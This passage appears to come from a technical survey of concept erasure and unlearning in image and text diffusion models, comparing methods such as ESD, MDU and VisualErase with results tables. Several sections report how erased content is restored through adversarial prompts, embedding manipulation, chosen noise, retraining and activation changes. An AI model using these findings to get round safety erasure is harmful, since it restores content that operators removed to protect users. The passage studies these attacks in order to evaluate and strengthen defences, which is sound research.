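For each update, the trained copy partly generates an image of the concept. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image with and without the concept's name, and the update moves the trained copy towards the combination of the two predictions. ESD needs 1,000 updates and no collected images. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had instead retrained their model on filtered images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the I2P prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the new model's images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues found ESD about as effective against nudity as safe latent diffusion and retraining on filtered images.

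Ordinary guidance during sampling strengthens the erasure. If training leaves the unconditional prediction unchanged, prompting for the concept with a guidance scale of 7.5 gives a total scale of $-7.5\eta$, which pushes the sample strongly away from the concept.

Which weights are trained determines how broadly a concept is erased. Stable Diffusion reads the prompt through cross-attention layers, which connect parts of the image to words in the prompt. Training only these layers removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and barely affected other artists' styles. Training the other layers removed parts of the style from many artists' images. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend training the cross-attention layers to erase a named style and the other layers to erase nudity, which can appear in images whose prompts never mention it.

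ESD also inherits a bias from fixed negative guidance. The less related an output is to the concept, the more ESD favours it, even among harmless outputs. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) criticise this kind of suppression for damaging related but harmless content. They instead multiply the original distribution by $e^{-E(x)}$, where the penalty $E(x)$ is zero until an image's similarity to the concept passes a threshold. Harmless images therefore keep their original probabilities relative to one another. The training uses the gradient of the penalty with respect to the latent, so a text version would need another training method, such as reinforcement learning with a classifier's score as the reward.

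### Other image methods and their text counterparts

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort the image methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and interventions during generation. They count safe latent diffusion as concept erasure even though it doesn't change the weights. The table adds a judgement of how well each family fits a model like LLaDA, based on how the methods work.

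| Image method | What it changes | Counterpart in masked text diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a guidance target | Denoiser weights | Clear: train on guided probability vectors |
| Adversarially trained erasure | Weights, using prompts that undo the erasure | Clear: train against contexts that bring the text back |
| Closed-form editing | Matrices that carry the prompt into the image | Partial: edit the layers that store a fact |
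| Filtering prompt embeddings | The prompt's internal representation | Weak: no separate text encoder |

Closed-form editing calculates new weights directly, without repeated training. For a prompt embedding $c_{\text{erase}}$ and a replacement $c_{\text{target}}$, it looks for a matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert W c_{\text{erase}} - W_0\, c_{\text{target}} \rVert^2$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix in a cross-attention layer. The model might then treat "Van Gogh" as "artist". LLaDA has no cross-attention, since its prompt and answer form one sequence and pass through the same layers. Changing how those layers read a word in the prompt would also change how they read it in the answer. Researchers have made closed-form edits to facts in ordinary language models, which is a closer match, but these edits suit single facts better than broad themes.

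Editing a model's response to one word can also leave related concepts intact. *Receler* (Huang, Chang et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that has unlearned "car" but still draws jeeps. The method inserts small modules after the cross-attention layers and trains them on ESD's target. It alternates between optimising a prompt to bring the concept back and training the modules to resist that prompt. The modules add 0.37% to the size of the denoiser, and a penalty limits their effect to the image regions that the concept's name attends to.

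*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that adversarial training can lower image quality. It adds training on content the model should keep, and finds that modifying the text encoder works better than modifying the denoiser. *AEGIS* (Li et al., 2026) doesn't need such content because it adjusts the direction of the erasure update to interfere less with what the model should retain.

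*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Diffusion Large Language Model Unlearning* applies a version of this approach to text diffusion models. It trains one model to write contexts that elicit forgotten information, while the diffusion model learns not to reveal it. These contexts can include text on both sides of a blank, because a text diffusion model uses both to fill it in.

SAFREE, the prompt filter that other image experiments used alongside guidance, has no such close equivalent in LLaDA. Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives the prompt only as the text encoder's output, so a filter can remove a concept from that output before generation starts. LLaDA's input vectors each represent a single token without its context, and only the denoiser's own layers combine them into the meaning of a request.

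### Image models that generate tokens

Some image models generate pictures one token at a time, so they show how ESD can be adapted to discrete output. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) applies ESD's formula to these models' logits. Its target is the token formula for a negative prompt with scale $\eta$, where $p(v)$ is the frozen model's probability for token $v$ with no prompt and $n(v)$ is its probability with the concept as the prompt.

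A direct translation of ESD failed. An earlier method, EAR, generated one image with the concept and another without it, then compared predictions across the two. After a few tokens the images had little in common, so the predictions differed for many reasons besides the concept. When Shakibania and colleagues used this method to train the model Liquid to forget the Coca-Cola brand, its images degraded badly before the brand disappeared.

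They fixed this by giving both predictions the same partial image, taken from a run that contains the concept, so that only the prompt differs. They also trained on every token at once, which started to remove the brand within 20 updates, whereas training on single tokens had no visible effect after 40. Finally, they trained the model to match the whole target distribution instead of one token drawn from it. Together, these changes cut the rate of detected nudity on the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 91.6% to 3.2%.

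The shared context is easy to provide in masked text diffusion, because the denoiser can read the same partly masked answer with and without a prompt. The rare-token problem is harder to avoid. In the earlier four-token example, a target with $\eta = 1$ would teach the model to give the nonsense token D a probability of 5.9% instead of 0.1%, and changing the sampler's guidance scale later would not undo this. Text tolerates such spreading of probability much less well than images do, since many image tokens are nearly interchangeable, as Shakibania and colleagues point out.

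### Masked Diffusion Unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch. Lee, Jeong and colleagues introduced Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU) in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (May 2026). They reason that fine-tuning teaches a fact by pulling the model's prediction with a prompt away from its prediction without one, so unlearning should pull the two back together.

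The method needs a forget set of questions and answers. For each pair, it masks a random share of the answer's tokens and makes two predictions for the masked positions. The model being trained is given the question, while a frozen copy is given masks in place of the question. The frozen copy's prediction, called the anchor, is the training target.

In one example, the question is which leadership author was born in Taipei on a certain date, and the answer is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa". When Lee and colleagues masked the question and the name, the frozen model filled in "Rizvi Alvi", born in Karachi. The visible words were enough for it to produce a name, but not the right one. Training a model to match this prediction should therefore remove the fact and keep the grammar.

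MDU measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. If $x$ is the question, $m$ the masked question, $y_t$ the partly masked answer and $M$ the set of masked positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p^{\text{new}}_i(\cdot\mid x, y_t)\;\Big\|\;\tfrac{1}{Z_i}\,p^{\text{old}}_i(\cdot\mid m, y_t)^{\tau}\Big)$$

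The temperature $\tau$, between 0 and 1, controls how closely the target follows the anchor. If the operator also has a set of answers to keep, MDU adds ordinary training on them.

For questions in the forget set, MDU with $\tau = 1$ trains the model towards the prediction without a prompt, which corresponds to a classifier-free guidance scale of 0. ESD trains towards a scale of $-\eta$, which reverses the prompt's influence. MDU only removes that influence, so it avoids the ratio of probabilities that promotes rare tokens.

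### What the temperature does

At $\tau = 1$, the target is the anchor itself. At $\tau = 0$, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely. For values in between, the loss splits exactly into two parts, apart from a constant:

$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{new}}\,\big\|\,p^{\text{anchor}}\big) \;-\; (1-\tau)\,H\big(p^{\text{new}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, so lowering $\tau$ puts less weight on matching the anchor and more on making the prediction as uncertain as possible. Lee and colleagues also relate the target to a blend of the two predictions, $(p^{\text{new}})^{1-\tau}(p^{\text{anchor}})^{\tau}$. But at $\tau = 0$, that blend would leave the model unchanged, while the loss pushes it towards random tokens.

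Because the vocabulary is so large, the target becomes nearly random well before $\tau$ reaches 0. Suppose the anchor gives one token 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest of LLaDA's vocabulary. The leading token keeps only about 22% at $\tau = 0.75$ and less than 1% at $\tau = 0.5$. The effect is weaker with a real anchor, which concentrates more of the remainder on a few plausible words, but it still helps explain why readable answers return only near the top of the range.

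### Results on TOFU and RWKU

TOFU is a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Lee and colleagues trained LLaDA on it for 1,000 passes and Dream for 300, so that the models could answer the questions, then tried to remove what the models had learned about 20 of the authors. They compared MDU with six methods from ordinary language models, adapted by replacing the usual likelihood with the masked model's training loss.

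Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the answers it should forget, and gradient difference combines this with training on the answers it should keep. NPO and SimNPO use bounded versions of gradient ascent. Weighted gradient ascent puts more weight on tokens the model is confident about. DPO trains the model to prefer an invented answer to the true one.

The table gives ROUGE-L scores from 0 to 1, which measure how much of the correct answer's wording a response reproduces in the same order. Scores should be low for the 20 authors ("Forget") and high for other invented authors ("Retain").

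| Method | LLaDA: forget | LLaDA: retain | Dream: forget | Dream: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.348 | 0.361 | 0.456 | 0.487 |
| Gradient difference | 0.533 | 0.676 | 0.426 | 0.783 |
| NPO | 0.372 | 0.726 | 0.361 | 0.742 |
| SimNPO | 0.485 | 0.804 | 0.297 | 0.853 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.696 | 0.370 | 0.821 |
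| DPO | 0.479 | 0.796 | 0.517 | 0.852 |
| MDU, $\tau=0$ | 0.069 | 0.868 | 0.191 | 0.904 |
| MDU, $\tau=0.25$ | 0.135 | 0.857 | 0.277 | 0.899 |
| MDU, $\tau=0.5$ | 0.098 | 0.853 | 0.158 | 0.931 |
| MDU, $\tau=0.75$ | 0.078 | 0.684 | 0.284 | 0.842 |
| MDU, $\tau=1$ | 0.034 | 0.511 | 0.199 | 0.903 |

MDU lowered LLaDA's score on the forgotten authors from 0.884 to between 0.034 and 0.135. At temperature $\tau = 0$, it did so with almost no loss on the other authors. LLaDA's lowest score on the forgotten authors and its worst retention both came at $\tau = 1$, which doesn't match Lee and colleagues' statement that lower temperatures forget more and higher ones preserve more.

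RWKU tests knowledge about real people that the models learned during their original training. Lee and colleagues removed ten public figures, one at a time. They had no set of answers to keep, so they could not use gradient difference. The next table gives ROUGE-L scores for fill-in-the-blank questions about each figure and about related subjects.

| Method | LLaDA: figure | LLaDA: related | Dream: figure | Dream: related |
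|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.488 | 0.551 | 0.418 | 0.504 |
| Five other methods (range) | 0.058–0.098 | 0.246–0.261 | 0.193–0.308 | 0.367–0.471 |
| MDU, $\tau=0$ | 0.015 | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.395 |
| MDU, $\tau=1$ | 0.108 | 0.431 | 0.262 | 0.475 |

The expected trade-off does appear here. On LLaDA, MDU at $\tau = 0$ removed more of the targeted knowledge than any other method and also preserved more knowledge of related subjects, although the score for related subjects still fell by 40%.

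### Garbled text and false answers

ROUGE-L can't distinguish a refusal from nonsense or a confident mistake, and MDU produced all three. One of TOFU's invented authors, Rajeev Majumdar, was born on June 9, 1951. When asked for the date, LLaDA returned broken fragments of words at $\tau = 0$. At $\tau = 1$, it answered in a fluent sentence that he was born on October 26, 1951. This answer gets the day and month wrong but still leaks the correct year.

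Perplexity shows the same split. LLaDA's median on the forgotten questions was 25,452 at $\tau = 0$, 3,347 at $\tau = 0.5$, 42 at $\tau = 0.75$ and 16 at $\tau = 1$. For the other authors, it stayed close to its original value of about 3 at every $\tau$.

At $\tau = 1$, the model sometimes declined to answer, replying that it had no specific information about a book. In other cases it named Bruce Willis instead of Bruce Lee as the star of *Enter the Dragon*. A person who has asked a company to delete their data may be no better off if the model invents facts about them. A fluent but false answer to a request for dangerous instructions may be less useful to an attacker, but a reader who follows it could still get hurt.

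Measurements inside the model also suggest that forgetting was incomplete. Lee and colleagues measured, for each token, how far the model's prediction given the question diverged from the anchor. MDU reduced this divergence by 20.6%, from 2.67 to 2.12, for tokens that carried stored knowledge, such as names, and barely changed it for grammatical words. MDU therefore acted mainly on the intended tokens, but most of the gap it was supposed to close remained.

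### Why memorised facts resist

Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, trace this to the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. If $q$ is the model's prediction and $p$ the anchor's, the gradients with respect to the logit of token $v$ are

$$\text{MDU: } q(v)\Big[\log\tfrac{q(v)}{p(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{reversed: } q(v) - p(v)$$

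When the model is almost certain of one token, the two terms in MDU's bracket nearly cancel for that token, and $q(v)$ is close to zero for all the others, so the update almost vanishes. With a uniform anchor and LLaDA's vocabulary, MDU's gradient is larger than the reversed loss's when the model gives the memorised token 90% probability (1.26 compared with 0.90). At 99%, MDU's gradient is 0.16, compared with 0.99 for the reversed loss, and at 99.9% it is only 0.019.

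Most memorised tokens are in that range. After training on TOFU, LLaDA gave the correct token a probability above 99% at 77% of the positions that Garber and Tirer checked. Nine passes of training with MDU's loss at $\tau = 1$ left 19% of positions above that level, and nine passes with the reversed loss left 0.9%.

The anchor can also leak the answer. Masking the question hides it from the frozen model, but random masking of the answer may leave "Yun-Hwa" visible and make "Hsiao" easy to guess. Garber and Tirer therefore mask the entire answer when they compute the anchor. Shakibania and colleagues, by contrast, needed to condition both predictions on the same partial output. Their method subtracts one prediction from the other, so the effect of the shared context largely cancels. MDU uses the anchor directly as its target, so anything the visible tokens reveal becomes part of that target.

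The enhanced method, EMDU, combines the reversed loss with the fully masked answer. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on TOFU from Garber and Tirer's own runs, all at $\tau = 1$.

| Method | LLaDA: forget | LLaDA: retain | Dream: forget | Dream: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.822 | 0.808 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| MDU | 0.113 | 0.467 | 0.258 | 0.394 |
| Reversed loss only | 0.031 | 0.644 | 0.000 | 0.512 |
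| Fully masked answer only | 0.032 | 0.409 | 0.000 | 0.636 |
| EMDU | 0.030 | 0.802 | 0.000 | 0.855 |

Either change alone suppressed the forgotten answers, but only the two together kept most of the other answers. MDU did much worse in these runs than in the original paper, especially on Dream, where Lee and colleagues reported a retain score of 0.903 at the same temperature. Garber and Tirer could not reproduce the original figures because the released code was incomplete and came without trained models. They also found that the code's default setting takes the answers to keep from a part of TOFU meant for evaluation, which could inflate retention scores. MDU's advantage over the six older methods is therefore uncertain. In Garber and Tirer's comparison, NPO and SimNPO did better than MDU at retention on both models, and also at forgetting on Dream.

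EMDU mostly works by making the model return empty answers. It left 72% of LLaDA's answers about the forgotten authors empty, and 99% of Dream's, compared with at most 0.5% on other questions. This is probably because a model with no visible question or answer predicts that the text will end. Garber and Tirer consider an empty answer safer than a garbled or false one, and an operator can replace it with a standard "I don't know". On RWKU, where no answers to keep were available, 35% to 60% of answers were empty.

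Training the model directly to output end-of-text tokens worked less well, with a forget score of 0.137 and a retain score of 0.513 on LLaDA. Rewording the questions raised EMDU's forget score on LLaDA only from 0.030 to 0.090, so the model had not just learned to recognise particular sentences.

### From facts to harmful capabilities

An author's birthplace has a short answer, and a list of questions can cover most ways of asking for it. Harmful content is rarely so well defined. Gandikota and colleagues make this distinction for images, noting that unlearning usually starts from known training examples, whereas a concept such as nudity comes from a large and unknown part of the data. Such a concept at least has a recognisable look in an image, so a detector can check whether it is gone.

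A theme such as fraud has no fixed vocabulary or form in text. A scam message and a warning about scams may share most of their words, and a working set of instructions may contain no suspicious words. MDU could train on several hundred harmful requests and answers, but its loss doesn't specify which other requests belong to the same theme. The rewording test doesn't show whether unlearning extends to those requests either, since it covers the same facts in different words. A relevant test would keep entire topics out of the forget set and check whether the model still helps with them.

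ESD needs only a description of what to erase, so it seems better suited to a theme. No version for text diffusion models appears to have been published as of December 2026, but one could be built from existing methods. A frozen LLaDA could predict the masked words of a harmful answer under a neutral prompt and under one that asks for the harmful theme. The formula from *Obliviate* would combine the two predictions into a target, and the reversed KL loss would train the model to match it. The partly masked answers would have to contain the harmful content, because the two prompts may otherwise produce the same predictions for ordinary words. The target would also have a separate probability vector for each position, so it could suppress "shoot" more easily than "shoot people".

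Work on ordinary language models offers another way to create a training target from a description. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to behave, without any instruction, as it did when told to avoid a subject. The wording of that instruction matters. One specific to Harry Potter worked, whereas "Do not answer any question" produced worse forgetting and damaged other abilities. The method doesn't depend on writing from left to right, so a text diffusion model could also learn from the predictions it makes when given such an instruction.

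ELM, a method for ordinary language models from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), comes closest to erasing a dangerous capability. Like ESD, it trains a student model against a teacher. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological and cyber attacks, ELM lowered scores to near the 25% expected from guessing. General knowledge stayed high, and text about the erased subjects was more fluent than with two earlier methods.

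A low score on such a test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), researchers restored one unlearned model's accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, by changing its activations but not its weights. They concluded that current methods mostly hide knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

Even after a fact is completely removed, a model may keep the capability, because it could work out the missing step from general knowledge. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests this by first rewarding a model in training for readable answers that reveal nothing about a chosen algorithm. The model then has to recover the algorithm with different amounts of help. If a model can recover a dangerous procedure in the same way, developers would have to erase some of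 the chemistry or programming behind it, which would make the model less useful to legitimate users.

Developers can also plan for removal before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) directs knowledge from a chosen source, such as the Harry Potter books, into a part of the model that an operator can switch off. With that part off, the model resisted prompts designed to extract the books about as well as a model that had never seen them, and it relearned them at a similar rate under further training. The same design might work for a text diffusion model, but developers would have to retrain LLaDA and Dream to use it.

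## How the image methods fare when people try to bring the content back

Safe latent diffusion (SLD) removes most inappropriate images when the prompts come from ordinary users, but it fails on most prompts written to defeat it. How much such a failure matters depends on the attacker's access to the model. Kim and Qi group attacks on erased image models by how much access they need to the model's internals. A customer of a hosted service controls only the prompt. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also change the prompt's embedding, choose the starting noise or retrain the model. That person can also switch guidance off, so tests of attacks that go beyond the prompt mostly concern erasure, which stays in the published weights.

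### Reworded prompts

The mildest test checks whether a defence still works when the prompt describes the unwanted content without naming it. Huang and colleagues erased ten everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and had ChatGPT write 50 reworded prompts for each. One prompt for "airplane" described a stealth bomber over a desert. They compared their own method, Receler, with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a closed-form edit of the cross-attention layers. The first two columns give the share of images that still showed the erased object, and the last gives the share of prompts for other objects that still worked.

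| Method | Plain prompt | Reworded prompt | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.1% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| UCE | 17.1% | 42.4% | 81.6% |
| ESD | 17.1% | 39.9% | 75.9% |
| Receler | 14.9% | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Rewording the prompts more than doubled the failure rates of ESD and UCE, although nobody had designed the new prompts to defeat them. Receler did much better on average, but after it removed "automobile" from a model, the model still drew an automobile for 62% of the reworded prompts.

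Some prompts produce unwanted content without describing it. Kim and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for Barbie as the face of famous paintings, and it imitated Munch's *The Scream*, which the prompt never mentioned. A negative prompt helps only if the operator has thought of that painting. Steering the model away from four versions of *The Scream* removed Munch's style and kept Barbie, though the evidence is a few sample images.

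### Adversarial prompts against guidance

Adversarial prompt sets test whether prompts worded to get around safety measures can bring the content back. Choi and colleagues ran the widest comparison, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts for nudity. The table gives attack success rates, with a range for Ring-A-Bell because it has three versions.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff |
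|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90–93% | 85% | 66% | 95% |
| SLD medium | 93–96% | 91% | 68% | 95% |
| SLD max | 69–80% | 79% | 51% | 89% |
| SAFREE (prompt filter) | 37–53% | 53% | 28% | 61% |
| Safe text embedding guidance | 27–33% | 33% | 32% | 58% |
| Fixed negative prompt | 17–21% | 34% | 18% | 45% |
| UCE | 12–16% | 30% | 12% | 36% |
| ESD | 2–5% | 15% | 30% | 24% |
| Concept removal guidance | 1–2% | 3% | 6% | 16% |

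SLD's medium setting gave no protection. Its max setting did worse than a plain negative prompt on every set, although it had clearly done better than one on ordinary I2P prompts. This fits Yu and Moon's criticism that SLD pushes hardest where the image least resembles the unsafe concept. The negative prompt may also have done better because it listed only words for nudity, while SLD's default list covers twenty kinds of unsafe content.

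Concept removal guidance had the lowest attack success rate in every column. It also worked on the newer models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, where attacks succeeded 2% to 9% of the time, compared with 6% to 21% for a fixed negative prompt. Switching to a faster, deterministic sampler raised the negative prompt's failure rate on MMA-Diff from 45% to 60% but lowered that of concept removal guidance from 16% to 10%.

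Violence was harder to suppress than nudity. On Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, concept removal guidance still failed 25% to 30% of the time. Na and colleagues tested their classifier-based method, safe text embedding guidance, on violence with four newer or faster models. Without guidance, 88% to 98% of the images were harmful. The strongest setting reduced this to between 20% and 32% but also changed the images considerably, especially on the fastest model.

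### Repairing safe latent diffusion

Later methods improve SLD and SAFREE by adding another form of guidance. Kim and colleagues added their safe denoiser, which steers away from unsafe example images. *Decoupled Safety Control* added a controller that determines at each step how to correct the image. Both papers used the same prompts and scoring and report identical figures for the unmodified model, SLD and SAFREE, so their attack success rates can go in one table.

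| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| SLD and safe denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| SLD and controller | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE and safe denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |
| SAFREE and controller | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

MMA-Diffusion is the hardest set for SLD and SAFREE because its prompts don't explicitly mention nudity, so there is little in the text to detect. The safe denoiser instead compares the developing image with unsafe pictures, which probably explains why it helped SLD most on this set. The controller also relies on the state of the image during generation. Replacing any one of its five stages with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 17% to between 39% and 49%. With the controller,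 harmless images were no less realistic but followed their prompts slightly less closely.

These figures are probably optimistic. The prompts come from published collections whose makers had not seen the newer defences, and prompts written against a particular defence might succeed more often. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive prompts may still get past their method.

Failure rates also vary widely between laboratories. On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, ESD failed 2% to 5% of the time in Choi and colleagues' tests, 46% in Kim and colleagues' and 56% in Huang and colleagues'. SLD's failure rate ranged from 48% to 96% across the same three papers, depending partly on its setting. The teams selected different prompts, used different samplers, and may have used different versions of each defence. A ranking within one table is therefore more informative than any single rate.

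### Training against adversarial prompts

Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, did best on Ring-A-Bell's nudity set, where Huang and colleagues measured a failure rate of 1.1%, compared with 49.5% for UCE and 55.8% for ESD. Its advantage was smaller on P4D's nudity prompts, where it failed 31.2% of the time, compared with 51.9% for UCE and 54.3% for ESD. For violence, Receler still failed 59.2% of the time, which suggests that the prompts it found during training covered only part of that broad theme.

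Adversarial training accounted for much of Receler's improvement on reworded prompts. Without it, the erased object appeared in 26.3% of images instead of 17.6%. Image quality on harmless prompts did not suffer, with an FID of 14.1 for Receler and 14.3 for the unmodified model.

### Changing the prompt's embedding

Embedding tests check whether the concept can still be reached through the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, including combinations that no written prompt would produce. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, alongside five prompt-based tests and one that uses no text. Its comparison includes two adversarially trained methods. AdvUnlearn, from *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training*, modifies the text encoder, and STEREO alternates erasure with a search for tokens that restore the concept.

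The table gives attack success rates for models that had either Van Gogh's style or nudity removed. "Prompt" is the highest rate in the five prompt-based tests.

| Method | Van Gogh: prompt | Embedding | No text | Nudity: prompt | Embedding | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96% | 60% | 76% | 70.5% | 3.5% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 32% | 8% | 60% | 20.0% | 46.5% | 39.0% |
| RECE | 64% | 40% | 72% | 4.9% | 21.8% | 41.5% |
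| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 44% | 68% | 0.7% | 49.3% | 44.9% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn stopped nearly every adversarial prompt but failed almost half the time when the tester could change the embedding. For Van Gogh's style, it did worse on this embedding test than ESD, which had no adversarial training. STEREO did much better, probably because its training includes a search over learned tokens, which resembles the test. The unmodified model's 3.5% for nudity is a poor baseline, because a model that readily produces nudity should not be harder to exploit than an erased one.

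Guidance can provide a second safeguard at this level if the operator still controls the sampler. Na and colleagues added several guidance methods to a model already trained to avoid violence, then tested the combinations against ordinary adversarial prompts and learned embeddings. Their own method best balanced safety with similarity to the original images.

### Starting from chosen noise

The text-free test checks whether some starting noise still leads the model to the concept when there is no prompt. Every erasure method except VisualErase did badly. For nudity, the test's success rate against eight earlier methods was between 39% and 48%, about the same as the 42% for the unmodified model. For Van Gogh's style, only STEREO had a rate clearly below the unmodified model's, at 46% compared with 76%.

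The results of the text-based and text-free tests differed most for a celebrity's face. After STEREO erased Taylor Swift from the model, all six tests based on prompts or embeddings had a success rate of 0%, while the text-free test succeeded 94% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the model can still draw the face, but it doesn't prove that all the necessary information is in the weights. The starting noise contains as many numbers as the latent it turns into, so carefully chosen noise could carry some of the picture. Running the same test on a model that was never trained on images of Taylor Swift would show how much the noise contributes.

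### Retraining an erased model

Weight-level tests check how easily a little further training brings the concept back. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) retrained models from which ESD or UCE had removed ten objects, including a church, a golf ball and a French horn. The retraining used either example pictures of the object or a diffusion model's predictions. An image classifier then measured how often the object appeared.

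| Stage | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After retraining on predictions | 76.7% | 48.8% |
| After retraining on example pictures | 47.0% | 58.3% |

ESD removed the objects almost completely, but retraining on predictions brought them back to their original level. Both kinds of retraining took less than seven minutes in a timing test on a single consumer graphics card. These erasures are therefore only a minor obstacle for anyone who can retrain the model.

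Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts had remained in the model, but the experiment does not fully establish this. Developers use retraining on example pictures to teach image models new things, so it might have worked even if the erasure had been complete. The results for artistic styles add to this doubt. A measure of how well the images matched the artist's style averaged 0.22 before erasure, 0.09 after ESD, and 0.67 after retraining on example pictures. Restoring old knowledge alone can't explain a score three times the original. How to interpret the retraining on predictions depends on whether the predictions came from the erased model or the original one. Liu and Zhang describe them as the erased model's own, but their notation leaves some doubt.

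A fairer test would compare the erased model with one that had never seen the concept. If the erased model learned the concept much faster, some of the knowledge must have remained. The Harry Potter experiment on language models made this comparison.

### Blocked or removed

There are two explanations of how erasure works. It may break the link between the prompt and the concept, so that the model no longer connects the words "Van Gogh" with his brushwork but can still generate his style if it is reached another way. Or it may shift the model's whole distribution, so that images in that style become unlikely whatever the prompt says, and the model has to relearn the style to bring it back.

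The usual goal of erasure requires only blocking prompts for the concept. Kim and Qi define erasure as successful if prompts that contain the concept don't produce typical images of it. ESD's training target changes the model's prediction when it is given the concept's name, and the prediction without a prompt changes only as a side effect. If this training only blocks prompts, an erased model should resist prompts for the concept but fail the text-free test. Xiang and colleagues found this pattern for most methods.

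They also tested the two explanations more directly by training separate models to erase Van Gogh's style from the prompted prediction, the unprompted prediction, or both. The table gives the success rate of the text-free test and the FID for harmless prompts. The unmodified model's FID was 14.0.

| What the training changed | Text-free success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with a prompt | 66% | 16.0 |
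| Prediction without a prompt | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with a penalty for other changes | 0% | 14.7 |

Changing only the prompted prediction left the style almost as accessible as before. Changing the unprompted prediction removed the style but damaged unrelated images, as one would expect if the training had moved the whole distribution.

It also mattered which weights were changed. When Xiang and colleagues trained only the matrices that carry the prompt into the image, prompts brought the style back just 2% of the time, but the text-free test still succeeded 46% of the time. When they trained only the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, the rates were 6% with prompts and 0% without text. The route from the prompt to the style and the ability to paint in that style therefore seem to depend on partly different weights.

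Some evidence suggests that ordinary erasure also shifts the model's distribution. STEREO partly succeeded in the text-free test on Van Gogh's style, and in Huang and colleagues' experiment, erasing one object with ESD cut the success rate for the other nine from 88% to 76%. A perfect block on one name would not have affected the other nine, but the same damage could occur if the erasure changed how the model processes related words. Blocking explains the results for most methods better, though the *VisualErase* experiments show that training can do more than block.

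### How VisualErase redirects the image

Xiang and colleagues train on pairs of pictures. One picture contains the concept, and the other is an edited copy without it. For Van Gogh's style, the copy is a realistic version of the same scene. For Taylor Swift, it has a different face, and for nudity, it has clothes. The method adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the latent of the first picture, $z_{\text{src}}$, which gives $z_t = a_t z_{\text{src}} + b_t \varepsilon$. It then trains the model to predict

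$$\hat\varepsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - a_t\, z_{\text{edit}}}{b_t}$$

where $z_{\text{edit}}$ is the latent of the edited copy. This is the noise that would be present if the edited copy were the clean image. A model that predicts it therefore moves towards the edited copy, even though it started from a noisy version of the original.

The model learns the same target with the picture's prompt and with no prompt. A further penalty keeps its predictions for noisy versions of the edited copies close to those of the frozen original model. In the experiments above, this penalty lowered the FID from 22.0 to 14.7. The method needs no adversarial prompts. Training took 14 minutes for Van Gogh's style, compared with 30 for STEREO, not counting the time to prepare the pictures.

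The 0% results for VisualErase need some caution. Each rate for Van Gogh's style is based on only 50 cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 6% despite a result of 0%. Largely the same team developed the text-free test and the defence, and the test examines the unprompted prediction that the defence trains directly. None of the seven tests involves retraining, so it is unknown whether VisualErase removes a concept more permanently than ESD does.

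### How the detector affects the results

Most of the nudity results rely on NudeNet, a detector that often mistakes other things for nudity. Xiang and colleagues found that it flagged armour, puppets, covered people and blurred shapes. They instead used a rule that combines NudeNet with a vision-language model and counts only recognisable anatomy. The table compares the two methods on one prompt-based test, UDA, and on the text-free test.

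| Method | UDA: NudeNet | UDA: new rule | No text: NudeNet | No text: new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 44.9% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
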